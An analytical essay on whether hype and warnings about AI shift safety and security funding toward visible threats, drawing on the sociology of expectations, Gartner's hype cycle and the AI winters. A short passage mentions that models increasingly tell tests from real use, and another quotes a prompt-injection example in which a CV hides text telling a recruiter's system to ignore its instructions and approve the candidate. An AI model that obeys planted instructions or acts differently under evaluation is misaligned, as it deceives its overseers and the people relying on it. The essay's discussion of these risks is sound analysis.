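# How inflated expectations redirect safety and security effort in AI development

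## The claim and how it can be tested

Companies, governments and foundations decide how to spend on artificial intelligence (AI) based partly on public statements about what it will do. These include promises, such as that AI will soon cure diseases, and warnings, such as that it will help criminals empty bank accounts. According to a recurring argument about new technologies, statements that go beyond the evidence draw money and attention toward threats that make headlines and away from failures that are harder to see, measure or fix. Applied to AI safety and security work, this is a causal claim that may hold for some kinds of spending but not for others.

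A hypothetical insurance company shows how the mechanism would work. Ten of its employees manage the risks of its AI systems. Six work on fraud, and four check whether the model that settles claims underpays certain customers. Almost nobody reports this error, because the customers do not know what they should have received. Then a video of a criminal using a cloned voice to persuade a cashier to transfer money spreads across the news. The directors double the team to twenty, assign all ten new employees to fraud, and move one of the four checkers there too. A year later, the video is no longer in the news, but the checker is still working on fraud.

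The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made an early version of the argument about nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). He called ethical concern a scarce resource and objected to using it on incredible futures while real developments went unexamined. Writers on AI have since made the same argument about other neglected problems. After warnings in 2023 that likened the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, an essay in Scientific American complained that AI companies' research reports steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios. The distraction hypothesis is the idea that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about AI's present harms. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, warns that an exaggerated AI threat to cyber security competes for the attention that Russia, food security and natural disasters deserve.

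Two of these writers disagree about which work is neglected. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, contrasts the "massive amounts of funding" for research on the safety of future AI with the small sums for groups that deal with harms from present systems. Wei Dai, who worries about catastrophe, argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that the neglected work is within that field, in problems too obscure for leaders and funders to grasp. Both could be right, but nobody can check either claim until it is clear which work is supposed to have gained effort and which to have lost it.

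### Hype, safety and security

An expectation is a publicly shared statement about what a technology will do, good or bad, that people act on. Hype is a rapid rise in attention and expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Disillusionment is the fall in both after a technology seems not to do what was expected, or a warning about one seems not to come true.

Other definitions of hype are in use, and the differences matter for testing the claim. Thais defines AI hype as any claim about a system's abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or theory. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly defines it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and adds that hype creates excitement as well as reporting it. Under either definition, a single exaggerated press release is hype even if it doesn't affect spending. *Deep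 Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) instead describes hype as a process in which expectations and attention rise and disappointment often follows. Only hype on that scale could change budgets across a whole field.

The words "at the time" matter because a fair test judges early claims about AI by what people could have known when the claims were made. In 2024, Thais listed the claim that language models can reason among the unsupported ones. By February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Whether a claim is later borne out does not show whether there was good evidence for it when it was made.

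Some judgement is still unavoidable. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) points out that nearly all scientific claims go beyond the existing evidence, since they generalise and predict. Calling one of them hype therefore requires judging what the communication was for and what counts as exaggeration in that setting. Intemann's example is a 2016 newspaper story about a stem cell trial in eighteen stroke patients. The article mentioned that the trial was designed to test only safety, but the headline was about a patient who could walk again. A count of false statements would miss most of what was wrong with that story. Intemann uses “hype” only for exaggerated benefits, but for the claim about AI, it must also cover exaggerated dangers, because both promises and warnings can shift budgets.

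AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour or ordinary use. AI security is work to protect AI systems from attackers, and to protect others from attackers who use AI. At the insurance company, underpayment is a safety problem and the cloned voice is a security problem. The difference is intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob can detect the error using a checksum, a short number that Alice computes from the text. But a person who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems look alike to Bob but need different tools. Security work also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

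Bengio and colleagues use "safety" more widely, to include malicious misuse. A project to stop people from planning biological attacks with a chatbot is safety work under their definition and security work by the test of intent. Anyone who counts grants can therefore mistake a change in a funder's labels for a change in its priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety should be defined broadly because narrow definitions lower the priority of useful research, such as theoretical work that does not follow the methods of safety engineering. If that is right, the choice of definition can shift effort even without hype.

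Three technical terms recur in the evidence. Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and alignment research is work meant to strengthen that tendency. Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular answer. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm easier, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

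The other two terms describe attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign could lead a driving system to label it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a language model will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C (2025) for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

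### Visible threats and hard failure modes

A visible threat is easy to picture, demonstrate or count, and so easy to report. A hard failure mode is difficult to detect, measure or fix. Visibility and difficulty are separate scales, so a problem can rank high on both or low on both.

Prompt injection is high on both. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts it first on its list of attacks on applications built with language models. Yet David C thinks it may never have a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, was just as notorious but turned out to be fixable. Attacks peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches, better defaults made them rare.

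Some problems are hard to solve and almost invisible. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This problem gives journalists nothing to film. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes the question of whether AI systems can do philosophy competently, which Dai considers neglected because it is still obscure to most people who matter. Many other faults also get little attention but are easy to fix. For example, a chatbot that confuses the day with the month makes no news, and a programmer can fix it in an afternoon.

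Dai's word for the first scale is "legible", meaning obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers. It is close to "visible" but specifies an audience, which is useful because a problem can be plain to engineers for years before a director hears of it.

Because publicity and difficulty are separate scales, funding that follows publicity can still go to a hard failure mode, as it does when news coverage of prompt injection leads to funding for research on it. The claim is most plausible for failures that are both hard and out of public view, like the insurance company's underpayments.

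### Four premises

The claim breaks down into four premises:

1. Expectations about a technology rise and fall in waves.
2. These waves move money and people.
3. What they move goes disproportionately to visible threats.
4. Work on hard failure modes is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Steady growth in attention, or a rise with no later fall, would count against premise 1. The premise does not require the full hype cycle described by the consultancy Gartner, in which expectations peak, collapse and then recover to a plateau. But a wave of attention is hype only if expectations near its peak exceeded what the evidence supported. If most forecasters were expecting too little, the surge was a late correction rather than hype.

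Premise 2 would be doubtful if budgets and hiring followed earlier plans despite sharp changes in media coverage, or if spending changed before the coverage did. A common cause is harder to rule out. When a new model can do something older ones could not, expectations and spending may both rise in response, without either affecting the other.

The word "disproportionately" in premise 3 needs a baseline, and the simplest is how effort was divided before the wave. If the new money is split as the old money was, or goes mainly to failures that nobody can demonstrate, the premise is false. The size of the dangers could serve as the baseline instead, but that requires estimating harm for the very problems whose harm is hard to measure. The relative size of the dangers still matters, because if cloned voices really do cost more than underpayments, the directors who watched the video learned something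 true, and moving people to anti-fraud work was sensible.

Premise 4 states the harm. It would count against this premise if work on hard failure modes grew equally among funders that the wave reached and funders that it didn't. It would also count against it if money for visible threats helped researchers address hidden ones. Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, the counterargument that an obscure problem sometimes has better-understood ones as prerequisites, so work on today's models can build the skills for the harder task.

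Neglect of hard failure modes is weak evidence for premise 4, because it can have other causes. Researchers may avoid a failure mode because it is hard and progress on it is slow. Dai's explanation also applies without a wave of inflated expectations, since problems that are obscure to leaders are likely to be obscure to funders in any year. Supporting premise 4 requires evidence that work on hard failure modes shrank, or failed to grow, because expectations changed.

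Dai also describes a loss of time that would not show up in any budget. If leaders hold back an AI system only while they can see unsolved problems, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the ones they can't see. Several commenters on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders hold back at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a scandal over the company's chatbot, Grok.

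### Shares and amounts

Suppose that each person on the insurance company's team costs $100,000 a year. Before the video the company spends $1 million, of which $400,000 goes to checks for underpayment. Afterwards the total doubles, and the directors could divide it in any of these ways:

| | Total | Fraud | Underpayment checks | Checks as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | $1.0 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
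| Shares unchanged | $2.0 million | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | 40% |
| Share falls, amount rises | $2.0 million | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | 25% |
| Amount falls | $2.0 million | $1,700,000 | $300,000 | 15% |

If the shares stay the same, the scare about voices doubles spending on checks. If checks get $500,000, they lose some of their share to fraud, but the company still does more of them than before. The company suffers an absolute loss in checking only if checks get $300,000, as happened in the story, because it then does fewer of them than before.

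Much of the disagreement over premise 4 comes from mixing up these rows. Thais writes that funding and people are limited, so prioritizing some questions "necessarily de-prioritizes others". This is always true of shares, because they add up to 100 percent, but it is true of amounts only if the total is fixed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues instead that the debate creates a false appearance of scarcity and that AI safety is not an either-or matter. That would be right about amounts if enough of the new money were additional, meaning that it would not have gone to safety or security without the wave. However, people are a tighter limit than money. A company can double a budget much faster than it can double the number of specialists who know how to audit a claims model, and the quickest way to staff the fashionable project may be to take one of them.

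Even the fall to $300,000 does not prove harm. If the directors had already planned to cut spending on the checks to $200,000, the excitement over the video may have preserved $100,000 of it. If a new regulation was about to raise spending to $700,000, the $500,000 outcome looks like growth but is $200,000 less than it would have been. Redirection is a change in expectations causing effort to be divided differently among threats. Crowding out is redirection in which work on one threat shrinks because work on another grows. A before-and-after table cannot establish either, because it does not show what would have happened without the change in expectations.

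Researchers who test AI systems face a similar difficulty and address it with uplift studies. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and how they perform it with a baseline such as the internet alone. Nobody can rerun the insurance company's year without the video, so the nearest substitutes are plans that the directors wrote down before it appeared and the budgets of similar companies whose directors never saw it.

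## How expectations about a technology move money and people

Since the 1990s, some sociologists have studied how talk about future technologies affects what people do in the present. The Expectations Network, which scholars in this field founded in 2002, described expectations as "fundamentally decisive in shaping the fortunes of new and old technologies". If that is right, premise 2 holds easily, but the field's case studies support a weaker claim. They show in detail how a promise becomes budgets, jobs and research plans, but rarely that the promise came before the money or the technical progress.

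Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or cells into people, illustrates both the process and the difficulty. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examines how hopes for it rose and fell in Britain, using documents going back two decades, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and focus groups with the public.

### From promise to research agenda

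The sociologist Harro van Lente described the process as a promise-requirement cycle in a 1993 thesis. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* (Dandurand, Claveau et al., 2020) calls the thesis a watershed for the field. The cycle starts with a broad promise. For xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissue in human patients, the promise was a limitless supply of organs. The idea had fallen into disrepute, but new gene-transfer methods revived it around 1990. Researchers hoped to mark animal organs with human genetic attributes so that a patient's immune system would accept them.

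When enough people find a promise attractive, the people making it gain a mandate: money and permission to work before they have results. The drug company Novartis funded the British firm Imutran, and kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the research. Permission mattered as much as money. Brown (2003) reports in *Hope Against Hype* that hopes of future benefit served to justify primate experiments that were among the most severe British law allowed.

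Sponsors then ask what requirements must be met for the promise to come true. For animal organ transplants, the main requirement was overcoming hyperacute rejection, the rapid immune attack that destroys the transplanted organ. A government regulator remembered thinking that once this was done, "it would all be plain sailing".

The requirements become research agendas because scientists who want funding work on what is on the list, and sponsors judge them by it. Other work in the same field can be neglected. The wording of a promise can also determine whose expertise is included. In one small example, the regulator told Brown and Michael that the British oversight committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because its members were there to deal with whole organs. The committee therefore had no specialist in another possible use of the science, grafting animal cells into the brains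 of people with Parkinson's disease.

When results come in, supporters adjust the promise and the cycle begins again. Xenotransplantation researchers, for example, found more immune barriers beyond hyperacute rejection. Brown, drawing on van Lente, explains that expectations can collapse abruptly because supporters must work ever harder to sustain them as doubts grow, until they no longer can. Novartis withdrew Imutran's funding almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown adds that people who gather around a promise tend to move on to newer fields that have not yet had disappointing results.

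### Why people act on promises they doubt

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as "real-time representations" of a technology's future, since they affect decisions now, whatever happens later. Sociologists call this property performativity, a term they share with the philosophy of language. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) explains that a person who says "I promise to feed the cat" is making a promise, not describing one. Expectations about technology work less directly. Many people describe a future, and the description leads others to invest, write regulations or change jobs.

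Expectations can be performative, meaning that they change what people do, without being self-fulfilling. By the early 2000s, the promise of xenotransplantation had led to a research programme, a great deal of animal testing and an oversight committee, but no supply of organs.

People can act on a promise about a technology without believing it. Dandurand and colleagues distinguish a person's own expectations from what that person thinks others expect. Their example is humanitarian workers who consider their organisation's spending on machine learning a waste but readily admit that most of their colleagues expect a lot from it. A manager in that position may approve the project anyway, because donors and rival organisations will ask about it. Hype could therefore affect an AI budget even if every director who voted for it had private doubts, and a survey of the directors' own expectations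 would not detect this effect.

Shared expectations can also get companies to invest when each has been waiting for the others to go first. Bakker and Budde argue in *Technological hype and disappointment* that excitement about hydrogen cars ended such a waiting game and led companies to compete in actual innovation as well as in the claims they made.

### How promises compete

Promises about a technology usually compete with other promises, and Sjoerd Bakker and colleagues introduced the term "arena of expectations" for the setting in which this happens. In *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies* (2011), "enactors" develop a particular technology and make claims for it, while "selectors" compare the claims and choose. Before a technology reaches the market, selectors have no stable figures for its price or performance, so they depend heavily on what enactors tell them about its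 future.

The study examines metal hydrides, solid materials that could store hydrogen in a car in place of a tank of gas or liquid. According to the study's working-paper version, these materials remained underdeveloped, yet their developers persuaded sponsors to keep them on research agendas for more than 40 years. In *Imagining a hydrogen economy*, Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer (2025) count three waves of enthusiasm for hydrogen as a whole since the 1970s, with declines after the first two. Metal hydrides are therefore good evidence that expectations keep money in a field. They are weaker evidence for premise 2, which is about waves, because their developers kept sponsors' support through steady persuasion even when the wider enthusiasm faded.

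*Competing expectations* (Bakker, 2011) points out that firms and governments can support only a few emerging technologies at once. Developers respond by spreading hopes for their own option and doubts about its rivals. A foundation choosing between research on cloned voices and research on underpaid insurance claims is in much the same position as a sponsor of hydrogen storage. It can rarely compare the two by measured results, so it compares accounts of what might go wrong. If some threats are easier to present than others, this comparison would redirect effort toward those threats.

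### Confidence, distance and memory

People tend to be most confident about a technology when they rely on research results they didn't produce. Brown and Michael explain this using the "certainty trough", an idea that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in a study of nuclear missile guidance. The scientists who run the experiments are more uncertain because they see how much can go wrong. Outsiders who object to the technology or are committed to a competing one are also more uncertain.

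Policymakers who dealt with xenotransplantation from a distance at first thought it would arrive soon. As they learned about the obstacles, fewer people remained confident. Company directors and foundation officers who fund AI work would often be among the confident, which would make them poor judges of when expectations exceed the evidence.

Scientists seem to contradict this pattern, because they often make the boldest public promises. Brown and Michael argue that one person can have two roles: a researcher who is cautious in the lab becomes a user of the research when looking for investors, and speaks with a user's confidence. Dandurand and colleagues add that people who work closely with a technology don't necessarily make better forecasts about it, since engineers often know little about the places where people will use it. For example, a claims manager may be better than a language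 model developer at judging how a model will affect an insurance company.

Everyone Brown and Michael interviewed remembered the failed hopes for xenotransplantation. Their interviews, which they call a small snapshot, therefore do not support accounts of hype in which new expectations erase the memory of earlier promises. The interviewees disagreed about whether the lesson applied to stem cells, then the newest field. A kidney surgeon thought it did not, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells would meet fewer obstacles. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls". People can remember a disappointment and still treat it as a special case, so a new field can raise money despite its predecessor's broken promises.

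### Warnings as promises

Most of this research concerns promises, but fears often accompany them. Brown argues that exaggerated risks and opportunities inflate each other. For example, an animal disease that spread to patients would matter much more if animal organs could replace human ones on a large scale. Selin (2006) finds that people also discussed nanotechnology in terms of both promises and threats from the start.

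A warning can go through the same cycle as a promise. At the insurance company, the cloned-voice video persuades the directors to approve ten new posts. The new employees need goals, so the company draws up requirements, such as detecting synthetic speech and checking every urgent transfer, and the directors judge the team on how well it meets them. After a year, ten people's jobs depend on cloned voices remaining a worry. Even honest employees may favour evidence that the threat is growing, because finding such evidence is part of their work.

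*Surfing the Hype Wave* (Alvial Palavicino and Konrad, 2015) provides the best evidence about specialists of this kind. It studied consultants in two heavily promoted fields, graphene and 3D printing, between 2012 and 2014. The consultants criticised exaggerated claims but also kept expectations high, both for the technology and for their own services. A consultant on AI threats would have a similar incentive to dismiss the crudest scares while insisting that the underlying danger is serious. This is an inference from a similar trade, since the study did not examine warnings.

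A promise offers investors a profit, so it can attract far more money than a warning. But a promise of organ transplants by a certain year fails publicly if the year passes without them, whereas a predicted disaster that doesn't happen may show that the precautions worked. A protective budget can therefore be harder to win but also harder to cut. Warnings can also drive money away. Dandurand and colleagues note that strongly negative expectations can stop people from exploring a technology at all, in which case there may be less to protect against.

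### Can critics feed hype?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel has argued that critics feed hype when they take its claims at face value. Thais cites him for the related observation that critics, like developers, describe technology in magical or superhuman terms. Suppose a critic in 1995 had warned that routine pig-organ transplants would soon spread animal viruses. Anyone who believed the warning would also have had to believe that the transplants would soon be routine, which is what the companies wanted investors to think.

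A critic's warning may be correct even if it makes a product sound powerful, and critics who assumed that a capability was coming will have been right to do so if it arrives. Vinsel's charge is strongest against critics who could have checked a claim and did not.

Some critics do test the systems they warn about. In Thais's account, outside researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial recognition systems, found gender and racial bias, and helped push the companies to make the systems safer. Another outside audit found that a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed most cases. Both warnings contradicted the marketing and concerned failures that an individual user would have struggled to notice. Warnings can therefore draw attention toward hidden problems as well as away from them.

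That defence does not help with systems that nobody has built yet. A critic who worries about them can only argue that if a system could do certain things, certain consequences would follow. Nordmann objected to this style of argument in nanotechnology. The alternative is to wait until someone can measure the danger, which is safe only if there is still time to prepare. So the disagreement depends partly on how long protective work takes, and studying hype cannot settle that.

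### How AI researchers produce and use hype

Thais's 2024 essay puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 level, and investors expected quick returns. Thais argues that this rewarded researchers for exaggerating how new their work was and how fast it was progressing, and for playing down problems with safety and reliability. In an extreme case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to improve its marketing claims. Some of the essay's examples of what AI cannot do are now out of date, but its argument about incentives does not depend on them.

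Benchmarks, the shared tests AI developers use to compare their systems, serve as the requirements in van Lente's cycle. A promise of machines that can see or reason is too vague to check, so researchers turn it into scores, and raising those scores becomes the agenda. Thais objects that many benchmarks measure something much narrower than the promise. For example, ImageNet covers only a limited, somewhat arbitrary set of object categories, yet researchers widely accept it as a test of general object recognition.

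Thais also describes an effect on research that aims to reduce harm. Studies of fairness often assume a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which makes sense only if the system is accurate in the first place. The belief that large, opaque models perform best draws researchers toward explaining such models after the fact and away from building models that people can understand directly. This redirection can happen without media coverage, because safety researchers start from the developers' claims and pay less attention to whether the product works at all.

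However, Thais gives no figures for how many researchers or how much money moved. A simpler explanation for some of the change is that large models attracted researchers because the models worked. The later gold-medal performance in mathematics makes that explanation stronger than it was in 2024.

Dandurand and colleagues spent 18 months with a unit of an international humanitarian organisation that was building an AI-powered mapping system, and they had access to its budgets and funding applications. Optimism about AI motivated people to join in and was enough to start the project. But the participants only seemed to agree; they had different ideas about what the technology was for, and the future they expected proved hard to bring about as planned.

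### Which came first?

Money and expectations may rise together because expectations attract money, because the prospect of money raises expectations, or because technical progress drives both. The history of xenotransplantation contains all three. Confidence that only one obstacle remained shaped the oversight committee, though it went well beyond what anyone had demonstrated. But a researcher told Brown and Michael that a large drug company drove the field because it saw a huge market for drugs that suppress the immune system. The Roslin researcher said of scientists seeking funds that "the pressure is to hype". The excitement came after real advances in gene transfer, and the collapse came after poor results in animals.

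British spending on gene therapy shows the effect of expectations a little more clearly. In 2003 the government promised £10 million over three years to revive the research, about six months after trials were suspended because two patients in a French study had developed leukaemia. Critics said the plan was too optimistic and distracted attention from basic health services. Recent good news can't explain the government's decision. But the leukaemia cases were evidence about the treatment's safety, and ministers could still reasonably have thought it might work.

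The hydrogen studies give conflicting evidence on whether expectations follow technical progress. *Credible expectations*, a study of the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme, found that expectations were credible when they built on recent progress and a well-supported path forward, which suggests that belief there partly followed results. It also found that officials dropped weaker technologies when the credibility of the wider plan was questioned. By contrast, *Expectations as a Key to Understanding Actor Strategies* attributes frequent and sudden changes of strategy at two car makers and in the German government to volatile expectations. Technology usually improves gradually, so progress alone is unlikely to explain sudden reversals. But a company may announce a new expectation to justify a decision it has already made, and three cases are too few to rule that out.

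None of these studies separates the three explanations. The best test would be a burst of hope or fear based on a mistake, such as a misreported experiment, because progress could not explain any spending that followed. Researchers could compare funders who believed the report with similar funders who never saw it. Metal hydrides come closest to ruling out progress as the explanation, since sponsors supported them for decades without a finished product. But the hydride developers were trying to keep a position they already held, whereas the claim about AI requires new expectations to take money or people away from other work.

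## Whether expectations rise and fall in waves, and whether those about AI were inflated

The best-known picture of a wave of expectations is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995 and now applies to a new list of technologies every year. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reports that Gartner serves more than 10,000 companies. The curve can therefore affect investment even if it is inaccurate, and its popularity is not evidence that technologies follow it.

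### What the curve measures

Linden and Fenn (2003), who worked for Gartner, set out the phases in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*:

| Phase | What happens | Share of the market using the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but only prototypes exist | None |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Suppliers multiply, though their products are costly or hard to use | Almost none |
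| Trough of Disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the media lose interest, and some suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Better products arrive, and companies learn what the technology is good for | Rising towards 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream companies adopt the technology | About 30% and rising |

Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mainly to the media and the second to better performance and wider use. A typical technology takes five to eight years to go through the phases, but some take two decades. They advise companies against buying a technology because it is fashionable or ignoring it because it no longer is.

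The curve plots visibility against maturity, but the names of its phases refer to expectations, and Shi and Herniman complain that users of the model switch between the two. A scandal about a chatbot makes it more visible while people come to expect less of it, so the curve would rise if it showed visibility and fall if it showed expectations.

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the curve. Early on they rely mostly on the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The charts are poor evidence for premise 1 because the analysts start with the curve and look for a place on it, so every technology they include will seem to be somewhere on a wave.

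The model also allows for many exceptions. According to Linden and Fenn, instant messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but stay in the trough for lack of demand, and others become extinct before reaching the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment, sometimes because of a terrorist attack, a disease outbreak or a few prominent articles. Because the model allows so many paths, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict it.

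Gartner describes the hype cycle on its website as "an objective map". The science and technology scholar Arie Rip called it a "folk theory" in 2006. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon give the reasons in *Technology hypes*: nobody had validated the model, its theoretical basis was weak, and people used its scientific look to lend authority to claims about the future.

### How often technologies follow it

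A folk theory can still be roughly right, but researchers have rarely tested whether this one is. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended basing it on an explicit mathematical model.

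Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and again found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. The two papers are not fully independent tests, because Martin Steinert co-wrote both and both rely on Gartner's records. Neither paper rejects the idea of hype. Dedehayir and Steinert suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through them.

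Case studies have found waves of expectations, but their shapes differ. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels interacted. Shi and Herniman also cite an analysis of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies it covered. This is better evidence than most because the analysis counted expectations themselves, not just publicity. But researchers tend to choose fields that are known for hype, so case studies cannot show how common the pattern is.

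*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) tried to estimate how often expectations rise and fall in waves by tracing breakthrough technologies over time. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread use. Many others spread without this rise and fall in expectations. Of all the technologies that fell out of favour after the initial excitement, about six in ten never recovered.

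These figures weaken Gartner's curve more than they weaken premise 1, which requires only a rise and a fall. If the fifth of all the technologies that completed the course are the same ones as the four in ten that recovered after falling into a trough, then about half of all the technologies fell into one (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Both inputs are rough, so this estimate is too, but it suggests that waves are common enough to take seriously and not so common that anyone can assume a particular technology is on one.

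*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a review from the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, concludes that Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well". Few of the technologies on the charts followed a recognisable cycle, and the charts missed most of the important technologies early on.

There is at least a plausible mechanism for waves of expectations. *Modeling Hype* describes a computer simulation in which people adjust their expectations to a technology's performance after a delay, while the media amplify current expectations. When performance improves, expectations overshoot. Disappointed customers then hold back, which slows the reinvestment that pays for further progress, until the technology improves enough for adoption to recover. The depth of the trough depends heavily on how strongly the media react and how slowly people revise their expectations. The simulation shows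 that these feedbacks can produce a hype cycle, but it doesn't show that they have done so in any real industry, and *Modeling Hype* calls the empirical evidence mixed.

### What remains after a peak

Press coverage of a technology can collapse while its developers carry on working. Stationary fuel cells, which produce electricity and heat for buildings, are a well-studied example. In 2001 the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Coverage and hopes then fell sharply, but the two researchers who analysed the coverage found that work on innovation continued largely as before.

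They offered two explanations. First, people lowered their expectations of fuel cells but kept the broader hopes that had justified them, such as a cleaner energy supply. Second, the excitement had already turned promises into requirements and lasting institutions. One-off conferences on fuel cells peaked in 2002, a year after the press coverage, and then declined somewhat, but regular conference series continued. From 2003 the European Union increased its commitment, assigning an extra €2.8 billion to hydrogen and fuel cells for 2005 to 2015.

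*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012), a later study by a team that included both researchers, found more change. It reports that the pace and direction of innovation shifted and that organisations reacted in different ways. An organisation's sensitivity to the wave depended on how fuel cells fitted its strategy, how much it needed outside approval and what role it played in the field. By the same reasoning, an AI safety team at a foundation that depends on public support would be more exposed to changes in mood than a team whose work a company needs in order to sell its product.

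Other parts of the hydrogen field suffered more. In *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, Bakker and Budde describe a community that struggled to raise research money, especially from private sources, after ten years of hype. Many of its members blamed their own earlier promises. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that disappointment with hydrogen and fuel cells did the most damage where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. This is consistent with the finding on stationary fuel cells that money tends to stay where someone has set up a programme to spend it.

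The insurance company's checker, still working on fraud a year after the video left the news, is in a similar position. If a wave of attention creates permanent posts, effort stays redirected after the wave ends. Someone comparing news coverage with budgets year by year may then see coverage fall while spending stays level, and wrongly conclude that the coverage never affected spending.

### The two AI winters

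AI has had two slumps in funding and interest, known as AI winters, the first of which came in the 1970s. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report in which the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Britain then withdrew support from AI research at most of its universities.

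The American defence research agency DARPA also cut open-ended AI research in the early 1970s, but disappointment with AI was only part of the reason. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had already directed the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, in every field. Some of the cuts might have happened even if AI had met expectations.

The second winter followed the boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought these programs in the 1980s, often with specialised computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Meanwhile, cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with the specialised ones. The market for the specialised machines collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending deeply soon afterwards.

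Neither AI winter shows how disillusionment affects AI safety work, because there was hardly any such work to cut. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want, but his warning was an essay rather than a funded programme. The closest thing to safety work in the 1980s was research on checking expert systems' rules for gaps and contradictions, and demand for that research depended on demand for expert systems.

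The winters do support premise 1, but some AI work continued under another name. Linden and Fenn point out that in the 1990s machine learning, then a branch of AI, merged with statistical methods and became "data mining". People who tracked only work labelled AI would have overestimated how much had stopped.

### Whether generative AI is in a trough

Generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content, first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020. By August 2024 it was past the peak, as BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported, and in 2025 Gartner placed it in the trough.

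Other measures show no such fall. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* summarises a study by Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez, who reasoned that disillusionment should appear in venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. They found continued growth overall, although media attention fluctuated. Website traffic dipped in mid-2023, which they suspect reflected university holidays. They suggest that frequent improvements keep resetting expectations before disappointment can set in.

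Growth in these measures does not rule out disillusionment. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) argues that indicators such as web traffic often miss what users feel and expect at a given moment. An employee might use a chatbot every day because the company requires it, while thinking less of it each month. Growth also does not show that expectations were reasonable. Venture capital investment rises while a bubble is inflating, so rising investment is compatible with inflated expectations that have not yet peaked.

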